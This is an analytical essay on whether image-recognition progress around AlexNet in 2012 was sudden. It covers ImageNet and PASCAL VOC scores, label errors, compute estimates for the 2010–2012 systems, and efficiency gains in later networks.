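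VOC scored programs by average precision. A program attached a confidence to each answer, and it scored well if its correct answers had higher confidence than its wrong ones. The mean over the 20 classes is called mean average precision. Unlike an error rate, it goes up as programs improve.

*The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge* (Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, 2015) compares every submission from 2009 to 2012 on the same 2009 pictures. This was possible because the organisers kept the old test pictures when they added new ones. In classification, the best score rose gradually, and all 20 classes improved between 2009 and 2012, though not in every year. In detection, most classes also improved gradually, but the trend was weaker.

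This record has no break in 2012. That year's winning classification entry, from a team led by the National University of Singapore, still used hand-designed features and a support vector machine, much as AlexNet's rivals did. It improved on the 2011 winners in every class except potted plants.

Part of the earlier progress probably came from data, since the number of images for training and validation grew from 7,054 in 2009 to 11,540 in 2011. It stayed at 11,540 in 2012, so the improvement in the final year came from something else.

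The break in VOC detection progress came after the VOC contest had ended. At the 2012 ImageNet workshop, researchers argued about how far AlexNet's result would carry over to VOC detection. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues addressed the question in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013), using a system called R-CNN. They described detection progress in 2010–12 as slow, with small gains from combining systems and making minor changes to successful methods. R-CNN raised mean average precision on the VOC 2012 test to 53.3%, a relative improvement of more than 30% over the previous best score.

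R-CNN picked out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. It stretched or squeezed each region to a fixed size and ran it through a network with AlexNet's design, which turned the region into a list of 4,096 numbers. A support vector machine for each class then scored the list.

One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the learned features. A system from the University of Amsterdam chose regions by the same method as R-CNN but described them with hand-designed features, and it scored 35.1% on the 2010 test. R-CNN scored 50.2%, or 53.7% with an added step that corrected the position of the boxes. The best earlier system of any kind scored 40.4%.

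VOC therefore shows the same break about a year later. This strengthens the case that progress before deep learning was slow, at least in detection, and that the change was not limited to one contest. But it is not an independent second case of a sudden advance, because the jump came largely from applying the ImageNet advance, and ImageNet's data, to a related task. VOC had far too few labelled pictures to train a large network from scratch, so Girshick and colleagues first trained theirs on ImageNet's 1.2 million images and then adjusted it to VOC. The adjustment alone added eight percentage points.

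VOC also provides little evidence about the slope afterwards, since there were no more annual winners. ImageNet's detection task, which began in 2013, provides some. The first winner scored 22.6% with a system built mainly on hand-designed colour descriptors, using a convolutional network only to adjust the final scores. R-CNN later reached 31.4% on the same data. Russakovsky and colleagues report that the winning score in 2014 was almost double that of 2013, so detection also kept improving quickly after its break.

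### Label errors and the last contests

In 2015–17 the log of the error fell by an average of 0.23 a year, less than half the rate of the previous three years, though still well above that of 2010–11. This slowdown could mean that the fast period was ending, but by then the winning programs made so few mistakes that errors in the labels could account for much of the remaining error.

*Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough check of the labels so far. Seven trained annotators rechecked the 50,000 validation images, with suggestions from several AI models. They concluded that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, including those on the 3.8% of images that show nothing from any of the 1,000 categories. Also, 33.3% of the images show objects from more than one category, but the contest accepted only one answer as correct. One picture labelled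 "pier" shows a suspension bridge and a cliff, and a snake labelled as a Saharan horned viper is a sidewinder, which to a non-expert looks almost identical.

Estimates of ImageNet's labelling problems vary. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports an estimate that about 20% of the validation set's labels are wrong. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), a partial check of 625 categories by the same group, found no correct category for about 5% of images. The share of images with several valid labels ranges from 11% in one earlier study to 33.3% in the count by Volkov and colleagues, who attribute the higher figure to more exhaustive labelling. However, their annotators were not wildlife experts and may have been influenced by the models' suggestions.

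These percentages don't translate directly into contest scores. They come from the validation images, whereas the contest ranked programs on other images with hidden labels. Most researchers who study the labels measure top-1 accuracy, while the contest allowed five guesses, which makes a bad label less harmful. A program that recognises the sidewinder can still score a point by including "horned viper" among its other guesses. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) describes earlier work in which many top-1 errors turned out to be valid answers missing from the official labels. The top-5 rule was meant to avoid penalising programs for such answers.

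Bad labels can also make a model look better than it is. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models against the new labels, accuracy rose by five or six points for multimodal language models, which learn from text and images of many kinds. It rose by at most 1.2 points for models trained to predict ImageNet labels, and by only 0.05 for the strongest of them. A likely reason is that these models had learned the patterns in the original labels, including the mistakes.

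The 2017 winner may have benefited in the same way. Its top-5 error was 2.25%, but 3.8% of validation images have no valid category. If the hidden test images were similar, the winner's five guesses must have included the official label for at least 40% of the images with no valid category.

Labels that a program cannot be expected to match would have the opposite effect, because they set a floor under the error rate. Nobody knows how high that floor was in the contest. To show how much it would matter, the next table subtracts an assumed floor from every winning error rate and recalculates the yearly fall in the log of the remaining error.

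| Assumed floor | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–15 (average) | 2015–17 (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.23 |
| 1 point | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| 2 points | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.92 |

Assuming a floor of two points hardly changes the early figures and makes the change of slope in 2012 slightly clearer. But it reverses the result for 2015–17, when progress sped up with the floor and slowed by more than half without it.

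Label errors can account for a large share of strong models' measured mistakes. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examines ImageNet-Hard, a later test set built from ImageNet, with 10,980 images chosen because an earlier model had failed on them. For the five most accurate of 103 models, between 42% and 48% of the errors fell on images that checkers had flagged as mislabelled. The share in the original contest was probably lower, because choosing images that a model got wrong selects for bad labels as well as difficult pictures. But the winners of 2016 and 2017 were separated by only 0.75 percentage points, which is too small a difference to show whether image recognition itself was slowing down.

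## What compute explains about the 2012 result

The argument that hardware explains much of the 2012 result depends on whether the methods of 2010 and 2011, given AlexNet's resources, would have come near its error of 16.4%. If they would have stayed near 25%, most of the jump came from the method.

Nobody ran that experiment. By a rough count, AlexNet used about 50 times as many arithmetic operations as the best system published in 2011, which could explain a large part of the gap. But AlexNet needed no more machine time, and its hardware was probably cheaper, so greater resources explain none of the gap if they are measured by machine time or hardware cost.

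### What each system ran on

Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, put AlexNet's training compute at 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations. They describe two ways of making such estimates, and for AlexNet the two agree. One is to count the operations in the network:

training compute = 3 × (operations to classify one image) × (images) × (passes through the images)

The calculation includes a factor of three because working backwards to adjust the weights takes about twice as much computation as classifying the image. AlexNet needed about 1.4 billion operations to classify each image and made about 90 passes through 1.2 million images. Multiplying these numbers together, and then by three, gives roughly the published figure.

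The other way to estimate the training compute starts from the hardware. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports five to six days of training on two Nvidia GTX 580 graphics processors. Each card could do at most about 1.6 trillion operations a second. If the cards ran at 30% of that speed, which Erdil and Besiroglu often assume when they lack a better figure, training took 4.5 × 10¹⁷ operations.

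Both estimates are for a single network. The contest entry with 16.4% error averaged the predictions of five networks, which together took about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations to train. A fairer comparison uses the Toronto team's result for one network on the test images from the 2010 contest. The error was 17.0% in the final paper, although the abstract on the conference website still gives an earlier figure of 18.9%.

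The 2010 winner, a joint team from NEC's American laboratories and two universities, used far more machines. *Large-scale Image Classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2011) describes six sets of hand-designed features. Computing one set took 2 to 15 seconds per image on a single processor core, or 27 to 208 days for the whole training set. The team spread the work over 20 machines and finished each set in six hours to two days. It then trained the classifiers on 12 eight-core machines within a week. The team's contest slides, *ImageNet classification* (Lin, Lv and colleagues, 2010), list training times of about two days on two machines for the more compact features and seven days on three machines for the bulkier ones. If those times apply to each of the six sets, classifier training took 75 machine-days, which fits the 2011 paper.

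The system from Xerox's European research centre, which won in 2011, needed much less compute. Sánchez and Perronnin's *High-Dimensional Signature Compression for Large-Scale Image Classification* describes a version that used Fisher vectors, the long lists of numbers that Oxford's 2012 entry also used. It ran on one machine with two four-core processors, and each of its two kinds of descriptor, one for shape and one for colour, took about three and a half days. Its error on the 2010 test images was 25.7%, almost the same as the 25.8% that won the 2011 contest on different images. The contest entry may have differed in some details, and no running time for it seems to have been published.

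| | NEC team, 2010 | Xerox Fisher vectors, 2011 | AlexNet, one network, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on the 2010 test images | 28.2% | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| Hardware | 20 machines for features, 12 for classifiers | One machine with eight cores | One machine with two graphics processors |
| Machine-days | About 100 to 300 | 7 | 5 to 6 |
| Operations (rough) | 3 × 10¹⁶ to 6 × 10¹⁷ | 10¹⁶, at most 10¹⁷ | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ |
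| Published cost in dollars | None | None | None |

These figures cover only the final training. The teams also spent computing time on designs they later dropped, and none reported how much.

### Operations, machine time and money

Neither of the earlier teams published a count of operations, but their settings are enough for a rough estimate. For each image, the Xerox system compared 10,000 patches with 1,024 typical kinds of patch, using 64 numbers per patch. At about four operations per number, that is 2.6 billion operations per image, or 3.3 × 10¹⁵ for the training set. Training the classifiers adds about 1.1 × 10¹⁵, because each of the 1,000 classifiers made 200 passes over about 2,500 images, with 524,000 numbers describing each image. The system used two kinds of descriptor, so the total doubles to roughly 9 × 10¹⁵ operations.

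This leaves out some steps, such as computing the descriptors, but a machine of that type could do only about 10¹⁷ operations in seven days even at full speed. AlexNet therefore used at least five times as many operations as the Xerox system, and probably around 50 times as many.

The estimate for the NEC team is less precise. The team's classifier training took at most about 4 × 10¹⁶ operations, a tenth of AlexNet's total. The estimate for computing its features depends on how efficiently the processors ran, which the team did not report. If they ran at between 5% and 30% of their top speed, the whole system used between a sixteenth of AlexNet's total and slightly more than that total.

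In machine time, by contrast, AlexNet took slightly less on one machine than the Xerox system did, while the NEC team used perhaps 20 to 60 times as much as AlexNet and had the highest error of the three. AlexNet's hardware was probably cheaper too. A GTX 580, a card made for video games, sold for about $500, whereas an eight-core server typically cost several thousand. This comparison of purchase prices is only a guess, but it would have to be badly wrong for AlexNet to be the expensive system. The NEC team's slides list twelve names and AlexNet's paper lists three, so the Toronto team didn't have more people either.

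Inputs increased greatly between 2011 and 2012 if we count operations, as Hanson's argument needs, but not if we count machines, money or people. By those last three measures, the whole improvement looks like a gain in productivity.

In his 2019 reply, Hanson referred to the hardware and other resources devoted to a task, which is closer to measuring money than operations. A graphics processor gave a research team about ten times as much arithmetic as an eight-core server, for less money. That was an advance in hardware, but any rival team could have bought the same card, the GTX 580, which went on sale in late 2010, almost two years before AlexNet won.

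The rivals did not benefit in the same way, partly because much of their work made poor use of fast arithmetic. A linear classifier does only a few operations on each number it reads, so slow reading can leave the processor idle. The NEC team's largest set of features filled 1.37 terabytes, and Lin and colleagues calculate that loading it at 20 megabytes a second would take 19 hours. Sánchez and Perronnin found that reading uncompressed data was so slow that they could keep only one of their machine's 16 processing units busy. Compressing the data let them use all 16, and their compression method was the main subject of their paper.

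The NEC team's classifier training used about 5% of its machines' arithmetic capacity, compared with about 30% for AlexNet's training. A convolutional network reuses its filters across the whole picture, so it does a lot of arithmetic with each number it loads, which suits graphics processors. AlexNet's design was therefore part of the reason it performed more operations.

This argument is limited because describing the patches took a lot of arithmetic that a graphics processor could have sped up. A determined team could have used the cards to describe more patches in more detail. The benefit would have depended on how much the old methods improved with extra compute.

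### How much compute the old methods would have needed

Suppose that error falls as a power of compute:

error ∝ compute^(−b)

The exponent b measures how well a method turns extra compute into accuracy. To get from the 2011 winner's 25.8% to AlexNet's 16.4%, a method with exponent b has to multiply its compute by

(25.8 / 16.4)^(1/b)

This is an illustration, since nobody has shown that hand-designed systems follow such a law over so wide a range. It is useful because it shows how much the answer depends on b.

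| Exponent b | Fall in error from doubling compute | Extra compute needed to reach 16.4% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 13% | 10 times |
| 0.1 | 7% | 93 times |
| 0.05 | 3% | 8,600 times |

AlexNet's 50-fold advantage in operations is more than enough to explain the result if b is 0.2, but explains very little of it if b is 0.05.

For neural networks from 2012 onwards, Erdil and Besiroglu estimate an exponent of 0.154, with a 95% range of 0.075 to 0.229. That puts the break-even point at about 19 times, or between about 420 times at the low end of the range and 7 at the high end. But their exponent describes top-1 error for neural networks, not for the hand-designed features they replaced. Using it here would assume that the older methods scaled as well as neural networks, which is a large part of what is in dispute.

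Results from the hand-designed systems are better evidence. Sánchez and Perronnin measured accuracy with Fisher vectors of several lengths. In the contests, the joint Xerox and INRIA entry of 2012 lengthened its list of numbers per image, and the NEC team compared its best single method with all six sets of features combined. In the next table, an increase in size counts as an equal increase in compute.

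| Change to a hand-designed system | Top-5 error | Increase in size | Implied b | Extra compute needed to get from 25.8% to 16.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher vector, 2,048 to 32,768 numbers | 67.3% to 53.8% | 16 times | 0.08 | About 270 times |
| Fisher vector, 32,768 to 262,144 numbers | 53.8% to 43.9% | 8 times | 0.10 | About 100 times |
| Xerox and INRIA, about 64,000 to about a million numbers | 33.4% to 27.1% | About 16 times | 0.075 | About 400 times |
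| NEC, best single method to all six sets | About 35% to 28.2% | Up to 6 times | 0.12 or more | 40 times or fewer |

The exponents are around 0.1 and closer together than one might expect from such different systems. At those rates, a Fisher vector system with 50 times the compute would have reached an error of 16% to 19% on the 2010 images, compared with AlexNet's 17.0%. If the true ratio of operations was only five, its error would have been 21% to 23%. Compute, counted in operations, could therefore explain between about a third of the gap and all of it.

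These estimates are subject to two kinds of error with opposite effects. One is that making a Fisher vector 16 times longer takes less than 16 times the compute, because some of the work, such as finding and describing the patches, stays the same. The true exponents may therefore be higher than those in the table, which would support the hardware explanation.

On the other hand, the table assumes that improvement continues at the same rate well beyond what any hand-designed system reached. One reason to doubt this is that no hand-designed entry in 2012 beat the Xerox result from the year before. If returns were already shrinking at an error rate of about 26%, the calculations above overstate what the old methods could have achieved.

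How a team uses its compute also matters. Sánchez and Perronnin found that ten times as many training steps raised accuracy by only one or two points. Adding colour descriptors to shape descriptors cut their error from 32.1% to 25.7% for about twice the work, but this added a new kind of information, and a team soon runs out of new kinds to add. A team given AlexNet's resources might not have found good uses for them. The 2010 winner used at least 14 times as much machine time as the Xerox system and made more mistakes.

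Extra compute probably explains a substantial part of the 2012 gap, but a hand-designed system using the same number of operations would probably still have finished some points behind.

With only as many operations as the 2011 Xerox system used, AlexNet would have completed fewer than two of its 90 passes through the images. It probably could have done nearly as well with a third less training. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) trained a modern copy that reached 78.8% top-5 accuracy after 62 passes and 79.1% after all 90. But limiting AlexNet to the Xerox system's operations would have cut its training by 98%.

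The new method without the new hardware might therefore have lost to the old one, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit. Adding the hardware to the 2011 system first gives hardware a large share, while adding the network first may give the network no share, or even a negative one. Erdil and Besiroglu handle the same problem in later progress by averaging over every order in which the changes could be made, but nobody has the numbers to do this for 2012.

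### Comparisons under matched conditions

A comparison that holds the inputs fixed would avoid some of these problems. The R-CNN experiment came fairly close, but its network had also been trained on ImageNet, so it differed from the older system in training data and compute as well as features.

*Return of the Devil in the Details* (2014), by Chatfield, Simonyan and colleagues at Oxford, compared Fisher vectors with several convolutional networks on the same benchmarks. It paid particular attention to techniques that had helped the networks but that nobody had properly tried on the older methods. One was data augmentation, adding cropped and mirrored copies of the training pictures, which AlexNet had relied on heavily. Augmentation helped Fisher vectors about as much as it helped the networks, so some of the apparent advantage of deep learning came from a technique that either method could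 use. The networks still performed much better, but like R-CNN they had first been trained on ImageNet, and the study did not give the two methods equal compute.

The clearest evidence on compute comes from a network that LeCun and colleagues used in 1989 to read handwritten digits. In 2022 Andrej Karpathy, a deep learning researcher, rebuilt it and added modern techniques one at a time. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, these included a newer procedure for adjusting the weights, a simpler rule for how each unit responds to its input, and dropout. The test error fell by more than half with no additional compute or data.

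Ideas can therefore produce a large gain on the same hardware. The gain here was proportionally larger than the fall from 25.8% to 16.4%. AlexNet also used two of the techniques, dropout and the simpler response rule. The Toronto team found that, on a small set of photographs, a network with the simpler rule reached a given training error about six times faster than one with the older rule. This weakens the claim that AlexNet was a 1980s design run on better chips.

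Karpathy's experiment is limited as evidence about 2012 because it used 33 years of ideas, some of which came after AlexNet. It also involved a small problem with ten possible answers. The result did not hold for every modern idea. A miniature vision transformer, a newer type of network that does very well at large scale, performed poorly when Karpathy limited it to the compute of the 1989 network.

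Erdil and Besiroglu connect this to a distinction Christiano drew in 2021 between improvements that help at any scale, such as a better sorting algorithm, and those that help only once computers are large enough. AlexNet's design probably contained both kinds. Its simpler activation function, ReLU, would have been useful in 1989, but no computer of the time could have trained a network with 60 million weights.

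### Data and timing

Data is easier to account for than compute because the contest gave every team the same images. The training set grew by only about 2%, from 1.26 million images in 2010 to about 1.28 million in 2012, which cannot explain why the error fell by nine points in one year. The extra images in the Toronto team's other entry lowered the error by only about one point.

However, AlexNet needed ImageNet, because earlier collections were much smaller. According to the slides by Lin and colleagues, the ImageNet contest had 120 times as many training pictures as the PASCAL classification task and 50 times as many categories.

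Larger datasets also changed which methods were worth using, even before anyone entered a deep network in the ImageNet competition. Sánchez and Perronnin tested short and long Fisher vectors on different amounts of data. The longest vectors beat the shortest by 0.7 points with ten categories and by 13.5 points with 1,000. In a separate test on Flickr photographs, going from 45,000 to 926,000 training images improved average precision by 0.6 points for the shortest vectors and 5.3 points for the longest.

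Large models had more to gain from ImageNet than small ones, whatever approach they used. The shared dataset therefore made large models more valuable for everyone, which supports part of the usual interpretation. But the dataset had been available since 2010, so its release does little to explain why the break came in 2012.

Earlier networks trained on graphics processors show some of what happened in those two years. *Flexible, High Performance Convolutional Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) describes deep convolutional networks trained on these processors at a Swiss research institute. It reports the lowest error rates published up to then on three benchmarks: 0.35% on handwritten digits, 2.53% on pictures of toys and 19.51% on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. That same year, the group's networks won a contest for recognising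 German traffic signs, making fewer mistakes than the people who took the same test.

A Swiss group had combined convolutional networks, graphics processors and record results at least a year before AlexNet. Seen this way, the advance took several years and several teams, and it was sudden partly because nobody had yet entered such a system in the ImageNet contest. If the Swiss group or another had entered a weaker network in 2011, the winning error rate might have fallen in two smaller steps.

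The earlier successes do not remove the jump altogether. CIFAR-10 pictures are only 32 pixels wide, and many vision researchers doubted that a method that worked on digits and road signs could handle ordinary photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. AlexNet showed that it could. Still, a forecaster who followed the smaller benchmarks in 2011 would have had some warning that was not visible in the ImageNet results alone.

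### The gain that nobody measured

Researchers have since measured how much less compute later networks needed to match AlexNet. These studies start from AlexNet, so they leave out whatever AlexNet itself contributed. Hernandez and Brown believe that AlexNet greatly reduced the compute needed to reach its level of performance, compared with scaling up earlier systems, but they did not try to quantify the reduction because it was harder to measure.

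They reason that the first system to do something new often saves far more compute than the improvements that follow. For example, scaling up DQN, an early program that learned to play Atari video games, until it played Go as well as AlphaGo could easily have taken 1,000 times as much compute. They suggest that new capabilities in general might be worth a factor of 100 or more in compute. These are informed guesses by two researchers who worked at OpenAI and who offer no calculation for image recognition.

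If the rough break-even estimates are right, hand-designed systems would have needed between 40 and 400 times the Xerox system's compute to reach 16.4% error. AlexNet's five networks together used about 250 times as much, so AlexNet would have saved little compute at that error rate, and the older methods might even have needed less. AlexNet saved a lot of compute only if the older methods were close to a limit. If they could never have got much below 25%, no amount of compute would have brought them to 16.4%.

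The result thus depends on the chosen error rate. Fisher vectors could already reach 30% with little compute, but they may have had no realistic chance of reaching 16%. Erdil and Besiroglu criticize measurements that use a single threshold for the same reason: compute looks important if the target is easy, whereas almost all the progress is attributed to algorithms if it is hard. Hernandez and Brown recommend looking at the whole curve of performance against compute when a single ratio comes out absurdly large.

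The original plan was to ask what an excellent team in 2012 could have done with a great deal of compute, but that can't be observed. The only apparent substitute was to hire clever physicists and mathematicians who had never learned modern methods and keep recent results from them, which would have been very expensive. One could feasibly run a narrower test by enlarging the published Fisher vector system step by step until it used as many operations as AlexNet, and recording the error at each size. A single modern graphics processor can do that many operations (4.7 × 10¹⁷) in less than a day, so most of the work would be adapting the old software.

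## Were efficiency gains after 2012 steady?

The compute needed to match AlexNet halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. The decline was fairly regular over periods of several years but uneven from year to year, and two of the five networks that set new records account for 63% of the gain. Later estimates based on statistical models can't show whether progress was steady, because the researchers who built the models assumed a constant rate. In recent work on language models, researchers also found that one large change of method can look like a steady trend when compute keeps growing.

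### Matching AlexNet with less compute

Hernandez and Brown measured how little compute later networks needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. They compared 15 newer networks with their own copy of AlexNet, which had 79.1% top-5 accuracy. For most of the newer networks, they ran public code with its suggested settings. They counted each network's operations only up to the pass through the training data at which it matched AlexNet.

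EfficientNet-b0, a small network from 2019, matched AlexNet's accuracy with 44 times less training compute. It needed four passes through the training data instead of 90, and half as much computation per image. Hardware improving at the original Moore's law rate would have become 11 times as efficient over the same seven years. Most researchers who heard the result were surprised that the gains were so large and regular.

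Five networks held the efficiency record in turn. The table gives each step's share of the total log gain because efficiency gains multiply. For example, two successive twofold savings contribute equally to a fourfold saving. The last column shows what the saving would have been by that year if the compute needed had halved steadily every 16 months from 2012.

| Network | Year | Compute saving over AlexNet | Gain on the previous record | Share of total log gain | Saving on a steady trend |
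|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 4.3 times | 4.3 times | 39% | 2.8 times |
| MobileNet v1 | 2017 | 11 times | 2.6 times | 25% | 13 times |
| ShuffleNet v1 | 2017 | 21 times | 1.9 times | 17% | 13 times |
| ShuffleNet v2 | 2018 | 25 times | 1.2 times | 5% | 23 times |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 44 times | 1.8 times | 15% | 38 times |

GoogLeNet and MobileNet account for 63% of the gain, whereas any two of five equal steps would account for 40%. The gains were therefore concentrated, though no single network dominates. The sequence starts with AlexNet, so it leaves out whatever compute AlexNet itself saved.

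The gains were less regular in timing than in size. No network set a record in 2015 or 2016. By 2016 a steady trend would have brought an eightfold saving, but the best network was still GoogLeNet, with a 4.3-fold saving. Two networks then raised the record almost fivefold in 2017. A forecaster who extended the 16-month trend would sometimes have been wrong by a factor of two or three, but would have been close at the end of the period.

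Contest scores and compute efficiency had different fast and slow years. ResNet won in 2015 and cut the winning error almost in half, yet ResNet-50 needed nearly twice as much compute as GoogLeNet to match AlexNet. The compute needed to reach AlexNet-level performance therefore showed no progress that year. ResNet's advantage appeared only at higher accuracy.

### How firm the 44-fold figure is

If Hernandez and Brown had counted only the first 62 of AlexNet's 90 passes, which were enough for nearly the same accuracy, the total efficiency gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. The halving time would have been just under 18 months, and GoogLeNet's share of the gain would have dropped from 39% to 32%.

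A change in the training schedule may matter more. The learning rate controls how much training adjusts a network's weights at each step, and researchers usually reduce it as training goes on. For AlexNet, Hernandez and Brown kept the original schedule, which cut the rate tenfold every 30 passes. On a similar schedule, many of the newer networks matched AlexNet on the 31st pass, just after the first cut. Hernandez and Brown therefore gave every network except AlexNet a smoother schedule, which often improved the measured saving by a factor of two to four.

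They don't report a run of AlexNet on the smoother schedule. If the schedule had helped AlexNet as much, the total saving would be between 11-fold and 22-fold, and GoogLeNet's step would shrink to between 1.1-fold and 2.2-fold, smaller than MobileNet's. Some of GoogLeNet's step, the largest in the sequence, may therefore come from a simple adjustment that anyone could have made to AlexNet, although better schedules are also algorithmic progress.

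Other choices in the study probably make the 44-fold estimate too low. Many later networks were larger than they needed to be to match AlexNet's accuracy, whereas AlexNet itself was about the right size. When Hernandez and Brown shrank ResNet-50 to a more suitable size, its efficiency improved 2.1-fold. Their copy of AlexNet also had better starting weights than the original, and they did little to tune the newer networks for early learning.

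They repeated the calculation at the accuracy of ResNet-50, 92.9% top-5, and found a tenfold saving in compute and a halving time of 17 months. This is some evidence that the 16-month figure isn't specific to AlexNet's accuracy, although both calculations end with EfficientNet. In machine translation, a 2017 system needed 61 times less compute than one from three years earlier, which implies a halving time of about six months. That comparison has only two points, so it gives an average rate but doesn't show the steps in between.

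Hernandez and Brown also describe a longer record from software for mixed-integer programming, a branch of mathematics used for planning and scheduling. Robert Bixby, who ran a company that sold such software, compared releases over 21 years on the same hardware and found that speed doubled about every 13 months. The trend was remarkably smooth, but it combined 1,892 problems, so a new idea that greatly sped up a few of them would barely have changed the overall trend. ImageNet is a single task, so we should expect its record to be less regular even if the underlying research is much the same.

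### A statistical model of 124 networks

Erdil and Besiroglu collected published ImageNet results for 124 image classifiers instead of retraining old networks. They took no more than three classifiers from any paper and estimated the compute behind each one. They excluded re-implementations and networks designed by automated search, including EfficientNet.

They then fitted a formula for top-1 accuracy, P:

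P = σ(C) × σ(D), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1. C stands for effective compute, meaning training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year, and D is the equivalent for data. Both are on a log scale. Because the formula multiplies the two fractions, unlimited compute can't fully make up for a shortage of data. The fitted values are

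C = 0.889 + 0.159 × (year − 2012) + 0.154 × ln(compute)

D = 1.783 + 0.019 × (year − 2012) + 0.063 × ln(images)

with compute and images expressed as multiples of AlexNet's. For AlexNet itself, the year and log terms are all zero, and the formula gives 0.709 × 0.856, or about 61% accuracy. The actual figure was about 63%. Doubling the compute raises the prediction by about two percentage points, and moving the same network forward one year raises it by about three.

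A year of better methods adds as much to C (0.159) as multiplying compute by e^(0.159/0.154), or about 2.8, which corresponds to a halving time of around eight months. Erdil and Besiroglu repeated the fit on many resampled versions of their data and got an average of 8.95 months, with a 95% interval from 3.55 to 25.40. At the ends of that interval, better methods might have cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.4 or a factor of 10 each year. The 16 months that Hernandez and Brown measured is well inside the interval.

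Erdil and Besiroglu divide the credit for an improvement using Shapley values, a tool from game theory that averages each input's contribution over every order in which the inputs could be added. Suppose that better methods alone would cut the error by 16 points and that extra compute would then cut it by another 8. If the compute came first, it would cut the error by 10 points and the methods would then cut it by 14. The methods therefore get credit for 15 points, the average of 16 and 14. With data as a third input, there are six orders to average.

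| Comparison | Fall in top-1 error (points) | Algorithms | Compute | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet to ResNet-50 | 23.7 | 65% | 35% | – |
| AlexNet to ResNeXt-101 | 24.0 | 71% | 29% | – |
| AlexNet to ViT-e | 27.6 | 42% | 44% | 15% |
| ResNeXt-101 to ViT-e | 10.0 | 30% | 42% | 28% |

The first two comparisons show no contribution from data because those networks trained on the same images. Algorithms get most of the credit for the early improvement and less than a third for the later one. Their share fell because teams greatly increased compute and data. The drop isn't evidence that algorithmic progress slowed, because Erdil and Besiroglu's formula uses a single yearly rate for the whole period.

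With a single rate, the model also cannot detect a trend break. If all the improvement in methods had happened in 2015, the fit would still spread it evenly across the years. Erdil and Besiroglu would have preferred to estimate a separate efficiency for each year, but they had too few networks, and most of those were from later years. They warn readers not to conclude that the pace of innovation was constant, because their data cannot reliably show whether it varied. Their nine-month figure is therefore an average that assumes a steady rate, so it does not prove that progress was smooth.

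### How the target changes the rate

Erdil and Besiroglu, who object to measuring efficiency at a single accuracy, used their model to estimate how much the choice of target changes the halving time:

| Target top-1 accuracy | Halving time (months) |
|---|---|
| 60% | 7.72 |
| 70% | 7.46 |
| 80% | 6.71 |
| 84% | 5.35 |
| 88% | 0.67 |

The halving time falls by more than a factor of ten from the top row to the bottom, but almost all of the drop comes at the end. It hardly changes between 60% and 80%. That agrees with the direct measurements of 16 and 17 months, since AlexNet and ResNet-50 are both in or near the 60% to 80% range.

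The formula helps to explain the collapse at 88%. With AlexNet's training images and the methods of 2012, σ(D) is about 0.86, so no amount of compute would bring the predicted accuracy above 86%. As a target approaches such a ceiling, the compute an old method would need tends to infinity, so small improvements in method appear to save enormous amounts. A halving time of 20 days is therefore weak evidence of how quickly researchers were having good ideas.

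This weakens any general claim about efficiency at the frontier, meaning the best accuracy anyone has reached. It has much less effect on the claim that the compute needed for a moderately accurate image classifier fell at a fairly regular rate.

### Error against compute

The dataset of 124 networks began as a smaller collection by Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues (2020), in *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning*. They compared the error of ImageNet networks with the number of operations in a single pass through each network and found that

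error ∝ compute^(−0.11)

Halving the error therefore takes about 2⁹, or 512, times as much compute, with a 95% interval of about 130 to 15,000 times. The paper's theoretical argument suggests that even in the best case, halving the error would take 16 times as much.

The exponent of 0.11 falls within the rough range of 0.075 to 0.12 for hand-designed systems in the previous section. That fits the idea that the old methods would also have improved with more compute. But the comparison is loose, because Thompson and colleagues used top-1 error and compared networks from different years. When they measured compute by the capacity of the training hardware instead, halving the error took about 2¹⁴, or 16,000, times as much compute.

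Compute explained 43% of the variation in error between networks. Year of publication explained another 12%, leaving 45% unexplained. Networks from the same year that use the same amount of compute can therefore differ a great deal in error, even if the average trend is smooth.

Three years of progress had the same estimated effect as a tenfold increase in compute, so the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 11 months. This estimate also comes from fitting a straight line over time, so it cannot show whether progress came in steps. Thompson and colleagues add that it may apply mainly to reaching old levels of performance with less compute, and not as much to setting new records.

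### Batch normalisation, a lump that the error record hid

Counting the resources behind progress can make an advance look more sudden, although Hanson expected it to make progress look smoother. For example, batch normalisation, a technique from early 2015, barely changed the best ImageNet error but cut the compute needed for training by a large factor.

The technique adds a step inside the network that shifts and rescales the inputs to every unit, so that across each small batch of training images they have an average of zero and a standard spread. The network then learns whatever scale and offset work best. This keeps a change in one layer from growing into a much larger change several layers later, so researchers can use higher learning rates without making training unstable.

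Ioffe and Szegedy's *Batch Normalization* (2015) tests the technique on Inception, a variant of the GoogLeNet design that won the 2014 contest. Without it, the network reached 72.2% top-1 accuracy after 31 million training steps.

| Network | Steps to 72.2% accuracy | Reduction in steps | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 31.0 million | – | 72.2% |
| With batch normalisation only | 13.3 million | 2.3 times | 72.7% |
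| Also retuned, learning rate 5 times higher | 2.1 million | About 14 times | 73.0% |
| Also retuned, learning rate 30 times higher | 2.7 million | 11 times | 74.8% |

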